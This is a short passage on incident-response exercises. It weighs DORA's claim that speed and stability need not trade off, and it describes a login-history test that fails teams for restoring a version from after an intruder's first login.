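DORA goes further and calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because its best-performing groups, nearly 40% of respondents, do well on both. This is only weak support for strict time targets. Those groups may do well because they have good tools and records. If so, pressing a badly equipped team to hurry would only cause more mistakes.

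The organiser can test for haste by including the login-history exercise described earlier. A team fails if it restores a version from after the stranger's first login, however quickly it does so. If a team runs out of time before finishing its checks, it should keep the system off or stay on an approved fallback, and the organiser should record the restoration as late.
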